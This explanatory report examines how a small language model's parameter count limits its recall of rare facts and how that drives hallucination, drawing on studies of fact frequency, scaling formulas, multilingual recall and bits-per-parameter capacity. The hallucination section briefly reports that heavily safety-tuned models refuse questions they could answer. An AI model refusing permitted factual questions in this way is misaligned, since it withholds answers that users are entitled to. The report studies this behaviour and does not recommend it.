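# Small language models and rare facts: how parameter count limits recall and what that does to hallucination

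## What it means for a model to know a rare fact

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Models differ greatly in how much they can answer from memory. A small model usually gives the capital of France as well as a large one does, but it does much worse on the founding year of a provincial museum. It often gives a wrong year, which researchers call a hallucination, when "I don't know" would have been a better answer. The model's size explains part of this pattern, and how its developers trained it to guess or decline to answer explains much of the rest.

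### Pre-training and parameters

Models learn nearly all their facts in pre-training. Developers split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that actually follows slightly more probable, and repeats this over trillions of tokens.

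Those internal numbers are the parameters. The model has no separate table of facts. If the training text often mentions that the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1932, then "1932" becomes a likely continuation of "The Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in", and in that sense the model has learned the date. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that the training text has no true-or-false labels, only examples of fluent language. A second stage, post-training, turns the raw predictor into an assistant that answers questions, and can also teach it when to decline.

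A model's size is its number of parameters. *Introducing Gemma 3 270M* (Lacombe and Kenealy, 2025) presents a Google model with 270 million. The Chinese company Moonshot AI, which publishes its models under the name Kimi, announced K3 with 2.8 trillion, about ten thousand times as many (Kimi, 2026). K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, meaning that it uses only some of its parameters for each token. Kimi lists 104 billion as active, under 4% of the total. In this report, a small model has roughly 100 million to 10 billion parameters.

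### Facts, and what counts as knowing one

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) treats a fact as an entity, an attribute and a value, such as Sydney Harbour Bridge, opening year, 1932. Li also requires that the value not follow from other facts or from regularities in language. A model can work out 17 times 23, or the plural of a word it has hardly met, by applying a general rule that covers endless cases. No rule gives the year in which a Linux users' club at a Chinese university first held USTC Hackergame, a hacking contest that Li uses as a standing test of new models. A model can know that the year was 2014 only if it picked that up from text. Arbitrary values like this one take up room in the parameters more or less one by one, so they are a natural place to look for an effect of model size.

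Parametric recall means answering from the parameters alone, without web search or a supplied document. Many assistants in daily use also search the web, a different ability that can give a small model facts its parameters don't hold.

What counts as knowing a fact is partly a matter of choice. Li counts right answers to single questions, but guards against lucky guesses. A model asked for a computer scientist's subfield must also name something verifiable, such as a paper or a co-author, because "operating systems" alone could be a decent guess. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) set a higher bar in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*. They ask four questions about each fact, two in the order in which the source text presents it and two in reverse, and sample eight answers to each. The model counts as knowing the fact only if more than half of its gradable answers to each question are right.

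The paper also defines a weaker condition, under which a model *encodes* a fact if it can supply the missing item after reading the original passage up to where that item appears. A model can pass this test and still fail the four questions, so a wrong answer doesn't show that the model doesn't encode the fact.

### The long tail

Writers mention the same few things over and over, which makes the frequency of facts in text extremely uneven. Zipf's law is the usual description. Rank the facts from most to least mentioned, and the number of mentions at rank *k* is roughly

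f(k) = C / k^α

where C is the count for the top fact and α, the exponent, sets how steeply the counts fall. Take an imaginary body of text with a million facts, the most common of which appears a million times:

| Rank of the fact | Mentions if α = 1 | Mentions if α = 1.23 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 10 | 100,000 | about 59,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | about 200 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 0.7 |
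| 1,000,000 | 1 | 0.04 |

A fact with an expected count below one may well not appear at all. The long tail is the many facts in the lower rows, each with a few mentions at most. Some evidence supports the steeper column. *Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) measured an exponent of about 1.23 across 65,026 concepts in OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly work. The exponent ranged from about 1 for broad fields to 3 or 4 for niche topics, so at least in academic subjects, the counts fall faster further into the tail.

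Suppose one model retains only facts with at least 100 mentions, and a larger one retains those with at least 10. (Both thresholds are invented, and in real models the boundary is gradual.) With an exponent of 1, the smaller model holds the top 10,000 facts, or 1% of the million, and the larger one holds the top 100,000, or 10%. Those facts account for about 68% and 84% of all mentions, respectively. If users asked about facts in proportion to how often people write about them, the two models would perform fairly similarly, but a test that drew facts evenly from the whole list would show a tenfold gap. This is one reason a small model can seem well informed in ordinary conversation and still have very poor tail coverage, the share of rare facts it can state correctly from its own parameters.

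Rarity is harder to measure than the formula suggests. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) observe in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* that the literature has no agreed definition of long-tail knowledge. Developers also seldom publish their training text, so researchers tend to estimate rarity from other sources. Li relies partly on the number of documents that mention an entity in Common Crawl, a large public copy of the web. Smith and colleagues count scholarly works on a topic, and Calderon and colleagues use Wikipedia page views. Page views measure how often people look up a topic, which may not match how often people write about it.

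### Three kinds of unfamiliar question

A fact may appear in the training text but only rarely. Li asks models about computer scientists with only 10 to 50 citations. Most of their papers are online, so they probably appear at least a few times in a model's training text. Larger models can retain facts with fewer mentions, but even one with 1.6 trillion parameters could not reliably name both the subfield and one real piece of work for researchers this obscure.

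A fact may also be absent from the training text. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) describes a model whose training text ends in September 2023. When a user asks about the most recent Summer Olympics, it names the Tokyo Games of 2021, although the Paris Games have since taken place. A more capable model given today's date might infer that the Paris Games were over, but extra parameters could not supply the medal table. Badhe and colleagues count events after the end of the training text as part of the long tail, which they call the "New Tail". That grouping is unhelpful for studying model size, because more parameters can help a model recall rare facts but cannot supply facts the text never contained.

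A model can store a fact but fail to recall it when a question reverses the order in which the source text presented it. Calderon and colleagues use the example of the band Oasis, who played their first gig at the Boardwalk club. A model may correctly answer where Oasis first played, but fail when asked which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it had encoded when the question followed the order of the source text, and 74% when the question reversed it. Rewording a question without reversing it made no significant difference in any of their 104 statistical comparisons.

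### Hallucination, abstention and unfaithfulness

A hallucination about a rare fact is a fluent, confident statement that is false about the world. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. DeepSeek-V3 has about 600 billion parameters, so the problem is not limited to small models.

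The alternative is to abstain, by declining to answer or saying "I don't know". Sometimes this is the only right response. In an example from Bang and colleagues, a model asked about Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookstore that does not exist, praises its collection of novels. Abstaining prevents the false answer but, as they note, adds nothing to what the model knows. Li warns that refusals in heavily safety-tuned models can also suppress answers the model could otherwise have given, on tens of percentage points of questions.

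"Hallucination" also has an older meaning, which still causes confusion. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the word to machine translation research, where it referred to translations unrelated to the source text. In work on summarization, it came to cover anything in a summary that the document did not support, whether or not it was true. This mismatch between the output and a supplied text is called unfaithfulness, and it is different from factual error. In the paper's opening example, a passage gives Sherlock Holmes's address as 221B Baker Street, a user asks where Holmes lives, and the model replies that he is a fictional character with no real address. The reply is true but unfaithful to the passage. A faithful summary can also be false if it repeats a mistake in the article. Because the input already contains the needed text in such cases,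 rates of unfaithful summaries are poor evidence about which rare facts a model has stored.

Bang and colleagues instead count a statement as a hallucination if it conflicts with the model's training text or its input. By this standard, the outdated answer about Tokyo is not a hallucination, because it agrees with what the model learned, although it would be one if judged against the facts. Hallucination figures from different papers can therefore be compared only after checking which standard each paper used.

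### The argument in four premises

A common explanation of why small models hallucinate about obscure subjects goes roughly as follows.

1. A model's parameters can hold only a finite amount of information.
2. During training, common material takes up that capacity first.
3. The tail is therefore cut off earlier in a smaller model, which loses more of the rare facts.
4. When a question calls for a fact that the model lacks, the model fills the gap with a guess.

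It is hard to dispute that a model's capacity is finite, but how much each parameter can hold is still an open question. Current estimates are a few bits. Li argues that, because the frequencies of facts follow Zipf's law, each model stores the facts above some frequency cutoff and lacks those below it, and that a model with more capacity has a lower cutoff. This is a reasonable hypothesis about what models store, and measurements across many model sizes can test it.

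The fourth premise does not follow from the other three. They imply that a small model will lack many rare facts, but it could abstain when it lacks one. Kalai and colleagues note that a model that always outputs "I don't know" makes no errors, and such a model would need hardly any parameters. OpenAI adds that a small model may find it easier to recognize its limits. A model with no Māori can decline a question in Māori, while a model with some Māori has to estimate how likely its answer is to be correct. Models that answer similar shares of questions correctly can also differ widely in how often they give false answers. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 24% correctly and its gpt-5-thinking-mini 22%. However, o4-mini gave false answers to 75% of the questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini to 26%, because o4-mini abstained on 1% and gpt-5-thinking-mini on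 52%.

An experiment's design can push a model to guess. Smith and colleagues asked for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, across 38 runs of different models, and instructed the model to provide only the list, without commentary. A model that could recall only four real references had no approved way to stop at four. Across 912 combinations of model and topic, they recorded one outright refusal. The invented references are good evidence of what the models could not recall, but much weaker evidence of what they would have done if the prompt had invited them to decline.

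One theoretical result does derive false answers from limited memory, though it needs an extra assumption. In *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, Guo and Li (2026; this is Jingwei Li, not the Li of the knowledge probes) consider a model that assigns every plausible statement a confidence that it is a fact. Only a tiny fraction of plausible statements are facts. The extra assumption is that the model is evaluated by log-loss, a penalty that grows without limit as the model becomes more confident in a wrong verdict. Guo and Li prove that when memory is too small for a perfect score, the best strategy is to give high confidence to all the facts and the same confidence to some falsehoods. Forgetting some of the facts or being uniformly unsure would do worse. This result is slightly at odds with the third premise, because every fact in their setting counts equally and the optimal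 model forgets none of them, whereas the argument from size requires rare facts to be forgotten first.

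## How recall depends on a fact's frequency and the model's size

To test whether small models lose rare facts before common ones, researchers need to measure how well models of different sizes recall a fact and how often that fact appears in their training text. Recall is easy to measure by asking the models questions. Counting how often a fact appears is much harder, because the text runs to hundreds of gigabytes and the same fact can be worded in many ways.

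### Counting the documents behind a fact

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) estimated how often a fact appears in a body of text by counting the documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", the relevant documents were those that mention both Dante and Florence. To find such documents, they ran an entity linker, a program that matches each name in a text to an entry in a database, on 2.1 terabytes of text, which took about three weeks. The questions came from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, two standard collections of factual questions with known answers.

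The count is rough because a document can mention Dante and Florence without giving his birthplace. The researchers read one document counted as relevant for each of 300 questions. A third of these documents contained enough to answer the question, and another 27% contained something useful. Even so, the pairing mattered. Among questions whose two names appeared together in fewer than five documents, the count for either name alone had no relation to accuracy. Having many documents about Dante and many about Florence therefore helps little if very few connect the two.

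Kandpal and colleagues then tested two families of models with public training text, BLOOM (560 million to 176 billion parameters) and GPT-Neo (125 million to 20 billion). In every model, accuracy rose with the number of relevant documents. The largest BLOOM model correctly answered about 25% of TriviaQA questions with around ten relevant documents and over 55% of those with around 10,000. On questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, it was over four times as accurate as the smallest BLOOM model, so the 560-million-parameter model must have got fewer than a quarter of these very common facts right.

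People who answered the Natural Questions items with the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them did best on the rarest ones, which is evidence against the idea that the correlation arises because questions about rare things are harder. However, reading an answer off a page is a different task from remembering it. The retraining experiment is better evidence. The team trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on C4, a large collection of web text. They then picked 100 TriviaQA questions from each frequency band (one to ten relevant documents, ten to a hundred, and so on), deleted every document relevant to those questions, and trained a second model on what remained.

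The second model did much worse on questions that originally had many relevant documents. The two models scored about the same on questions that had always had few, because the first model already got most of those wrong. The experiment is therefore good evidence that documents cause recall, but that evidence comes from common facts, where the first model was accurate enough for a drop to show. The comparison is also weakened because the deletions removed about 30% of C4 and the second model trained for 30% fewer steps, which made it slightly worse in general. A third model trained on a random 70% of the text would have shown how much of the drop came from this general decline.

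Kandpal and colleagues counted the documents relevant to each question in five separate text collections, then compared how the collections ranked the questions. The rank correlations ranged from 0.87 to 0.97, where 1 would mean identical order. A fact that is rare in one collection is usually rare in the others, which lends some support to estimating rarity from outside sources. Researchers still count directly when the training text is public. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) does this for the Pythia and OLMo 2 models, counting each of an entity's names separately as well as together.

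### How much size helps in the tail

Kandpal and colleagues also estimated how large a model would have to be to do well on rare facts. They took the Natural Questions items with fewer than 100 relevant documents and plotted BLOOM's accuracy against the logarithm of its parameter count. The points fell almost exactly on a straight line, which accounted for 98% of the variation in accuracy (R² = 0.98). Each tenfold increase in parameters therefore added about the same number of percentage points. If that trend continued, a model would need more than 10^18 parameters to match a human or a strong system trained for the task.

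That is over 350,000 times the size of Kimi K3. The paper's introduction uses a smaller figure, 10^15, as its example, and the required size varied considerably between model families and question sets. Both numbers seem best read as illustrations of how shallow the line is. The line can't continue forever because accuracy can't pass 100%, and the models behind it came from a period when the largest training runs used hundreds of billions of tokens, while current ones use trillions. The pattern itself has held up better than the forecast. Li cites it as background for a set of 1,400 questions used to estimate a model's size from what it can recall.

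Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) concluded in *When Not to Trust Language Models* that scaling mostly improves recall of popular facts and does little for unpopular ones. They built PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions generated from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and measured each subject's popularity by its monthly Wikipedia page views. Larger models did better across the whole set, where GPT-Neo with 20 billion parameters scored 25% and GPT-3 scored 35%. On the 4,000 least popular questions, GPT-Neo scored 15% with 6 billion parameters and 16% with 20 billion, and GPT-3 scored only 19%.

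Kandpal and colleagues, who had found scaling "highly beneficial" for rare facts, noted the conflict between the results. Part of the disagreement probably comes from where each team drew the line between rare and popular. Mallen and colleagues suspected that the older question sets contain mostly popular subjects, in which case a "rare" item from Natural Questions may be fairly well known by PopQA's standards. Guessing also makes the PopQA result harder to interpret. A model can often infer a person's country from their name, and when asked for a colour it can answer "red" and be right fairly often. Some of that 15% is therefore guesswork, which needs little stored knowledge and may vary little with model size.

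*Memory vs. Context?* (2026) has cleaner numbers for models that are small by current standards. On prompts such as "The capital of X is", covering six kinds of fact, recall rose with parameter count across 31 models. In the Pythia family it rose from 13% at 160 million parameters to 53% at 12 billion, and in the Qwen3 base models from 28% at 0.6 billion to 64% at 14 billion. Recall of national capitals and official languages was already at least 85% in models with 1.4 billion parameters or more, so most of the gains above that size must have come from the other four kinds of fact, such as which sport an athlete plays.

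### A formula for size and frequency

These studies treat frequency and size more or less separately. Smith and colleagues combine them in one equation, using the experiment in which models list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The topics come from six fields, with four in each, ranging from broad to narrow. In education, for example, they are "education" (5.9 million works in the OpenAlex catalogue), "girls education" (about 72,000), "school dropout" (about 19,000) and "school dropout prevention in rural areas" (32). The 38 runs produced 8,913 references.

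The automated service SourceVerify checked each reference. It searched OpenAlex, Google Scholar, Google Books and the registries of DOIs, the permanent identifiers that publishers give to articles. It then compared each field of the reference with the closest record. A matching field scored +1, an unconfirmed field 0 and a contradicted field −1, with intermediate scores for partial matches. The authenticity score is a weighted average of these field scores, with weights of 0.25 each for title and identifier, 0.20 for authors, and 0.15 each for year and venue. The average leaves out any field that the model did not supply, and a negative average counts as zero.

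If a model gives the right title, authors and journal for a real article, but the wrong year and no identifier, the reference's authenticity is (0.25 + 0.20 + 0.15 − 0.15) / 0.75 = 0.60. A second model, Kimi K2, then rated the work's relevance to the topic as 1, 0.5 or 0. Quality is authenticity multiplied by relevance. Many slightly wrong references to real works could average a quality of 0.6, so that average doesn't mean that 60% of the references are real.

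Four human reviewers also rated 288 of the references, and SourceVerify agreed with them on 94.4% of the ratings. All 17 disagreements concerned real papers that SourceVerify had failed to confirm, and in each case the model had got at least one detail wrong. SourceVerify passed no fabricated references as real, so if anything the scores slightly understate what the models recalled.

The main analysis uses 16 dense models, meaning models that use all their parameters for every token. They come from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families and range from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. The fitted formula is

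quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

where P is the parameter count and S is the number of works on the topic in OpenAlex. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Smith and colleagues chose this shape on the basis of a signal-to-noise argument, in which frequent facts leave a stronger signal and larger models have less noise.

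The paper doesn't state the unit of P, but it must be billions. If P were the plain number of parameters, the formula would give a quality above 0.999 for every model on every topic. With P in billions, the formula gives about 0.15 at 8 billion parameters and 0.69 at 405 billion for a topic of average size on the logarithmic scale (about 38,000 works). The actual averages across the topics were 0.19 for the two 8-billion-parameter models in the fit and 0.67 for the two with 405 billion.

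For a model with 8 billion parameters and a topic with 1,200,000 works, roughly the figure for climate change, the sum inside the brackets is 1.48 × 0.903 + 0.46 × 6.079 − 5.19 = −1.06, and σ(−1.06) is about 0.26. The same calculation gives the other values below. The last column gives the number of works a topic would need for a quality of 0.5, according to the same formula.

| Parameters | Quality, S = 1,200,000 | Quality, S = 32 | Works needed for quality 0.5 |
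|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.08 | 0.01 | about 190 billion |
| 8 billion | 0.26 | 0.04 | about 240 million |
| 70 billion | 0.58 | 0.15 | about 220,000 |
| 405 billion | 0.81 | 0.35 | about 780 |

The largest topic in the study, energy, has 8.6 million works. So according to the formula, a typical 8-billion-parameter model would not reach 0.5 on any of the 24 topics, while one with 405 billion parameters would reach it on all but about three, the narrowest.

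The table also helps with the dispute over whether size improves recall of rare facts. Going from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters adds 0.55 to quality on the common topic and only 0.31 on the rare one. But the relative gain is larger on the rare topic, where quality rises more than eightfold, while it roughly triples on the common one. The rare topic's curve is also nearly flat at small sizes, and going from 1 billion to 8 billion parameters adds just 0.03. Someone who tested only the rarest facts on models of modest size could easily conclude that size doesn't help, which may partly explain the PopQA result.

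The two coefficients also let us compare the effects of size and frequency. A tenfold increase in parameters adds 1.48 to the sum in the brackets. To get the same increase from frequency, S would have to rise by a factor of 10^(1.48/0.46), or about 1,650. S counts works on a topic, and a new paper about school dropout mostly adds new facts rather than repeating old ones. The factor of 1,650 therefore doesn't show how much more often a single fact must appear to make up for a model a tenth of the size. The factor also depends on the scoring. When Smith and colleagues checked only whether the model had produced the exact title of a real paper, the coefficients were 2.08 and 0.52, which makes a tenfold increase in parameters equivalent to a 10,000-fold increase in works.

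Smith and colleagues use the formula to estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on the rarest topic, but the published coefficients give about 33 trillion. Rounding doesn't explain the difference, since it could raise the result to only about 35 trillion. The discrepancy matters less than it might seem to, because the estimate is so sensitive to the size coefficient. Shifting that coefficient by its standard error of 0.09, with the others held fixed, gives estimates from 18 to 65 trillion. All these figures are also far outside the range of the data, whose largest dense model has 405 billion parameters.

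The largest model tested outside the main fit was DeepSeek V4 Pro, a mixture-of-experts model with 1.6 trillion total parameters. It scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas. These two scores are weak evidence that recall is worse on rare topics, because each comes from only ten references, and across all 24 topics the model's quality had almost no correlation with the number of works (0.02). The school dropout topic, the rarest, is also an odd test. OpenAlex lists 32 works under that phrase, so a model that kept to them would have to name nearly a third, whereas on climate change it can pick any ten from more than a million.

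### What small models recall and what they invent

Citation counts are a closer measure of how often a single fact appears, because each citation normally repeats a work's authors, title and year. Smith and colleagues looked up the counts for the references that models had recalled correctly. The median was 2,419 citations for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version. Across the ten dense models with enough correct references to compare, the median fell by more than half with a tenfold increase in parameters.

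This is probably the study's most direct evidence that larger models reach further into the tail, since it compares individual works and doesn't depend on how large a topic is. They still don't reach very far, because a paper with 806 citations is well known, while the obscure researchers in Li's probes have between 10 and 50. The medians cover only the works each model chose to list, though, and models may tend to produce the best-known ones first. A model might recall more obscure works if asked about them by name.

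The smallest models keep the form of a reference but lose most of the content. Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters produced 215 references, of which the service could verify 22. Eight of its nine references for political science were to the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy* (1971), with different years of publication. Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters used only 62 first-author surnames in 236 references, and an author called Smith appeared in all 24 topics. Citation layouts and the surname Smith are both extremely common in text, so even a very small model can learn them, but it lacks the particular names, titles and dates needed to fill in the layout.

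Besides inventing references, models often produce ones that are partly correct. At 405 billion parameters, 72% of Llama's references were fully verified and 13% were unverified. The figures were 63% and 18% at 70 billion parameters, and 30% and 42% at 8 billion. Many of the remaining references were real works with a wrong co-author, journal or year. A model can evidently retain only part of a record, which fits poorly with a sharp cutoff between facts it can recall and facts it can't.

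### How far to trust the formula

The formula accounts for 60% of the variation in quality across the 384 combinations of model and topic. Size alone accounts for 42%, and the number of works adds another 18 points. Averaging each model's scores over all the topics removes much of the noise, and log size then accounts for 79% of the differences between dense models. Including mixture-of-experts models at their total parameter counts lowers this figure only slightly, to 71%.

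The formula still leaves a lot unexplained, and some of the exceptions are large. Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 both have 8-billion-parameter versions, but Llama's scored 0.32 and Qwen's 0.05. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 scored 0.61, while the later Llama 3.3, which is the same size, scored 0.45. Mistral Large 2, with 123 billion parameters, scored lower than both. Smith and colleagues attribute the differences between families to training procedure and data, which is plausible, but they had no way to test it. The formula is useful for describing what tends to happen over a wide range of sizes, but it is a weak guide for choosing between two particular small models.

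The same curve might not describe birthdays or local history, because scholarly references follow a fixed format, appear in public indexes, and may be overrepresented in training text. OpenAlex counts are only a stand-in for frequency in the training text, and every request used the same prompt. The study is observational, so it can't separate the effect of size from whatever else changes when a developer builds a larger model. Kandpal and colleagues' retraining experiment gives stronger evidence about causes, but it tested only one model size.

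Matthew Smith, the lead author, also has a conflict of interest because he co-founded SourceVerify and has a financial stake in it. The other four authors ran the human check, left his ratings out of the reported agreement figures, and released the full set of verified references for the open models. Smith has a reason to present the service as accurate, but it's harder to see how his stake would create a relationship between recall and model size. The conflict therefore seems a smaller worry than the choice of a single domain.

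Recall rises less consistently with other measures of popularity. *Beyond Questions* (2026) sorts entities into three groups of 200 by the number of Wikidata statements about them, and reports recall, the share of the reference facts that a model produced. GPT-5.4 had a recall of 0.34 for both the least popular and the middle group, and 0.47 for the most popular. DeepSeek V3.2 rose from 0.35 for the least popular group to 0.47 for the most popular. Llama 4 Scout, with 109 billion parameters in total, stayed near 0.09 in all three. Scout may recall too little for popularity to make a visible difference, or the number of Wikidata statements may be a poor guide to how often people write about something. Smith and colleagues found a positive correlation between quality and the number of works in 37 of their 38 runs, so a flat result like Scout's is the exception.

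### The same fact in different languages

All 24 of Smith and colleagues' topics were in English, the language with the most training text. A fact that is common in English can be rare in Urdu or Bengali, so a model may recall it in English but not in those languages. Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, asked four models the same questions in five languages. The questions covered capitals (including the seats of counties and other regions), which country a place is in, and official languages. For the 2,500 questions about capitals, the percentages of correct answers were as follows.

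| Model | English | German | Hindi | Bengali | Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7 billion | 69 | 57 | 20 | 19 | 14 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 74 | 66 | 32 | 28 | 28 |
| Mistral, 24 billion | 80 | 60 | 30 | 29 | 29 |
| Llama, 70 billion | 86 | 74 | 44 | 37 | 31 |

Language affected accuracy more than model size did. Llama with 70 billion parameters scored less than half as well in Urdu as Mistral with 7 billion did in English. From the smaller Llama model to the larger, accuracy on questions about capitals rose by 12 points in English and Hindi but by only 3 in Urdu. Urdu gained more on the other two kinds of question (11 and 13 points), so the questions about capitals may understate how much size helps in Urdu.

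Some of the gap comes from the grading. The researchers marked an answer correct only if it contained the reference answer exactly as written, and names often have several spellings in Urdu or Bengali script. When a person checked 50 of the largest model's answers about capitals in each language, the automatic grade was right for 90% in English and 80% in Urdu. Most of the grading errors outside English were correct answers marked wrong. Even if this were true of all the grading errors in Urdu, the model's score there would rise only to about 51%, compared with 86% in English.

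Whether scarcity of text explains the rest is less clear. Datta and colleagues found that the models split Hindi, Bengali and Urdu into more tokens for the same amount of text, and that accuracy was lower where they split the text more. A name split into many small pieces may be harder to learn however often it appears. The study can't separate this effect from that of scarce text, because it did not count how often each capital appears in each language.

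Some of the wrong answers may also come from failing to recall a stored fact, as with the reversed questions about Oasis. One question asks for the capital of Irion County, Texas, whose county seat is Mertzon. Llama with 70 billion parameters answered correctly in English and German, but it answered "Albemarle" in Hindi and "Erie, Pennsylvania" in Urdu. Mertzon is very hard to guess, so the model must have stored the fact.

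## How many facts fit in a given number of parameters

Recall scores rise with model size, but they don't measure how much a model's parameters can hold. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) cites two of Meta's LLaMA models, which scored 48.9% with 7 billion parameters and 63.6% with 70 billion on a test of world knowledge. The larger model's score is 1.3 times as high, but that model may have stored ten times as much, because the test covers only a tiny part of either model's training data. To measure capacity, researchers invent facts, train models on nothing else, and check how much of the invented information the models retain.

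### Counting facts in bits

A bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely options. Choosing one of M equally likely options takes log₂ M bits, so the cost of a fact depends on how many values it could have had. Allen-Zhu and Li generated imaginary people and drew each person's attributes at random from fixed lists:

| Attribute | Possible values | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 67,200 | 16.04 |
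| University | 300 | 8.23 |
| Employer | 263 | 8.04 |
| Birth city | 200 | 7.64 |
| Major | 100 | 6.64 |
| Pronoun | 2 | 1.00 |
| Total | | 47.6 |

The biographies also give the city where each person works. This adds no bits because it is always the city of the employer's headquarters, which a model can work out from the employer.

A model may also know a fact partially. If it gives the right value a probability p, it still lacks log₂(1/p) bits, so the amount it has learned about that fact is

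log₂ M − log₂(1/p)

A model that gives the right birth date a probability of 1 has learned all 16 bits, and one that gives all 67,200 dates the same probability has learned none. A model that gives the right date a probability of a quarter has learned 14 bits, even though it might give a wrong date a higher probability. Allen-Zhu and Li add up these bits for all the people, add some bits for the names, and divide the total by the number of parameters. They also prove that, on random data, a model needs at least this many bits in its parameters to predict the facts this well, apart from some small terms.

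### Two bits per parameter

Allen-Zhu and Li trained models from scratch on biographies of 10,000 to 10 million people. The models had between 1 million and 500 million parameters and mostly followed the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Each biography had six sentences in random order, with 50 possible wordings for each attribute. Training continued until each fact had appeared 1,000 times, usually in different words. They call each appearance an exposure.

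The best models stored at least 2 bits per parameter at every size, and none stored more than 2.3. When the data contained less than about 1.8 bits per parameter, the models learned nearly all of it. The ratio was about the same for models with many narrow layers and models with a few wide ones, and for the LLaMA and Mistral designs. This is strong evidence that capacity is proportional to size, at least for small models and facts of this kind.

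The models could also use the facts they had stored. After further training on questions about half of the people, they could answer questions about the other half. Only models right at the limit of their capacity lost much accuracy, by a factor of about 1.2.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, repeated the test with facts about 20,000 to 500,000 people and models of 1 million to 40 million parameters. They also found about 2 bits per parameter, both in ordinary models and in ones that run the same layers several times.

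At this rate, a model with 1 billion parameters can hold 2 billion bits. At 47.6 bits per person, that is enough for about 42 million people. The true number would be slightly lower, because the names take up room too.

Allen-Zhu and Li extend the result to a 7-billion-parameter model, which could hold 14 billion bits. They believe this is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks, which they put at 20.5 billion words combined. But they counted words, not facts, so the comparison assumes a word carries less than 0.7 bits of knowledge on average. It also assumes that each fact appears about 1,000 times in training and that the model learns nothing else.

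### Exposures, junk text and numerical precision

Cutting the number of exposures from 1,000 to 100 reduced the best ratio to about 1 bit per parameter. Architecture also mattered more with less training. At 100 exposures, GPT-2 models stored about 1.3 times as much as LLaMA and Mistral models. Allen-Zhu and Li attribute the gap to a component of LLaMA and Mistral that is harder to train.

Low-quality text had a much larger effect. In another experiment, one-eighth of the training text described the people whose facts the researchers later tested, again with 100 exposures each. The other seven-eighths described people drawn from a separate pool of 100 million. Most people in that pool appeared once or not at all, so the models could learn almost nothing about them. The models stored about one-twentieth as much about the tested people as they did without the low-quality text.

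More training reversed much of the loss. At 1,000 exposures, the ratio for useful facts recovered to about 0.8 bits per parameter, still well below the 2 bits that models reach without junk. The junk seems to have slowed the learning of everything else. It can't have filled up the parameters, because the models retained almost none of it. Junk that kept repeating facts about the same 1,000 people did no harm. Putting a special marker at the start of each useful biography reduced the loss at 100 exposures from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2, presumably because the model could then distinguish useful text from junk.

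Developers often shrink a trained model by rounding its parameters, a step called quantization, which can reduce how much the model knows. Allen-Zhu and Li trained their models with 16-bit numbers. Rounding these to 8 bits had almost no effect on what the models knew, but rounding them to 4 bits cut their capacity from 2 bits of knowledge per parameter to 0.7. A gigabyte of memory holds 1 billion 8-bit parameters or 2 billion 4-bit ones, so by these figures the 8-bit model would hold 2 billion bits of knowledge and the 4-bit model only 1.4 billion. However, they tested only one rounding method, applied after training, and they suggest that good 4-bit models may need rounding during training.

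The table shows what each of these ratios would mean for a model with 1 billion parameters.

| Condition | Bits per parameter | People the model could hold |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 exposures | 2 | 42 million |
| 1,000 exposures, then rounded to 4 bits | 0.7 | 15 million |
| 100 exposures | 1 | 21 million |
| 100 exposures, seven-eighths junk | 0.05 | 1 million |

The last row is probably the closest to ordinary pre-training, where useful facts are scattered among much more text that nobody will ask about.

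### Why another method gives 3.6 bits

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimated that GPT-2-style models can memorize about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained the models on sequences of 64 random tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits, so each sequence carries 704. The sequences have no patterns, so a model can predict them only by memorizing them. They gave each model larger and larger collections until the total it had memorized stopped growing. A model with 6.86 million parameters levelled off at about 25 million bits, or some 36,000 sequences.

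Allen-Zhu and Li obtained the 2-bit figure by counting bits and tested quantization separately, although Morris and colleagues describe it as an estimate made through quantization. Both teams measure how much better a trained model predicts the data than someone who knows only how the data was generated, so the gap between their figures probably comes from the task and the training.

A model trained on random sequences only has to memorize them, and the tokens in each sequence always come in the same order. A model trained on biographies also has to learn sentence patterns and connect each name to its attributes wherever they appear in the text. Morris and colleagues also trained for much longer. Over a million training steps of 2,048 sequences each, every sequence in a collection of 36,000 appears more than 50,000 times. No experiment has varied these differences one at a time, so it isn't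 clear how much each contributes.

Numerical precision also made little difference here. Training with 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra digits stored no information.

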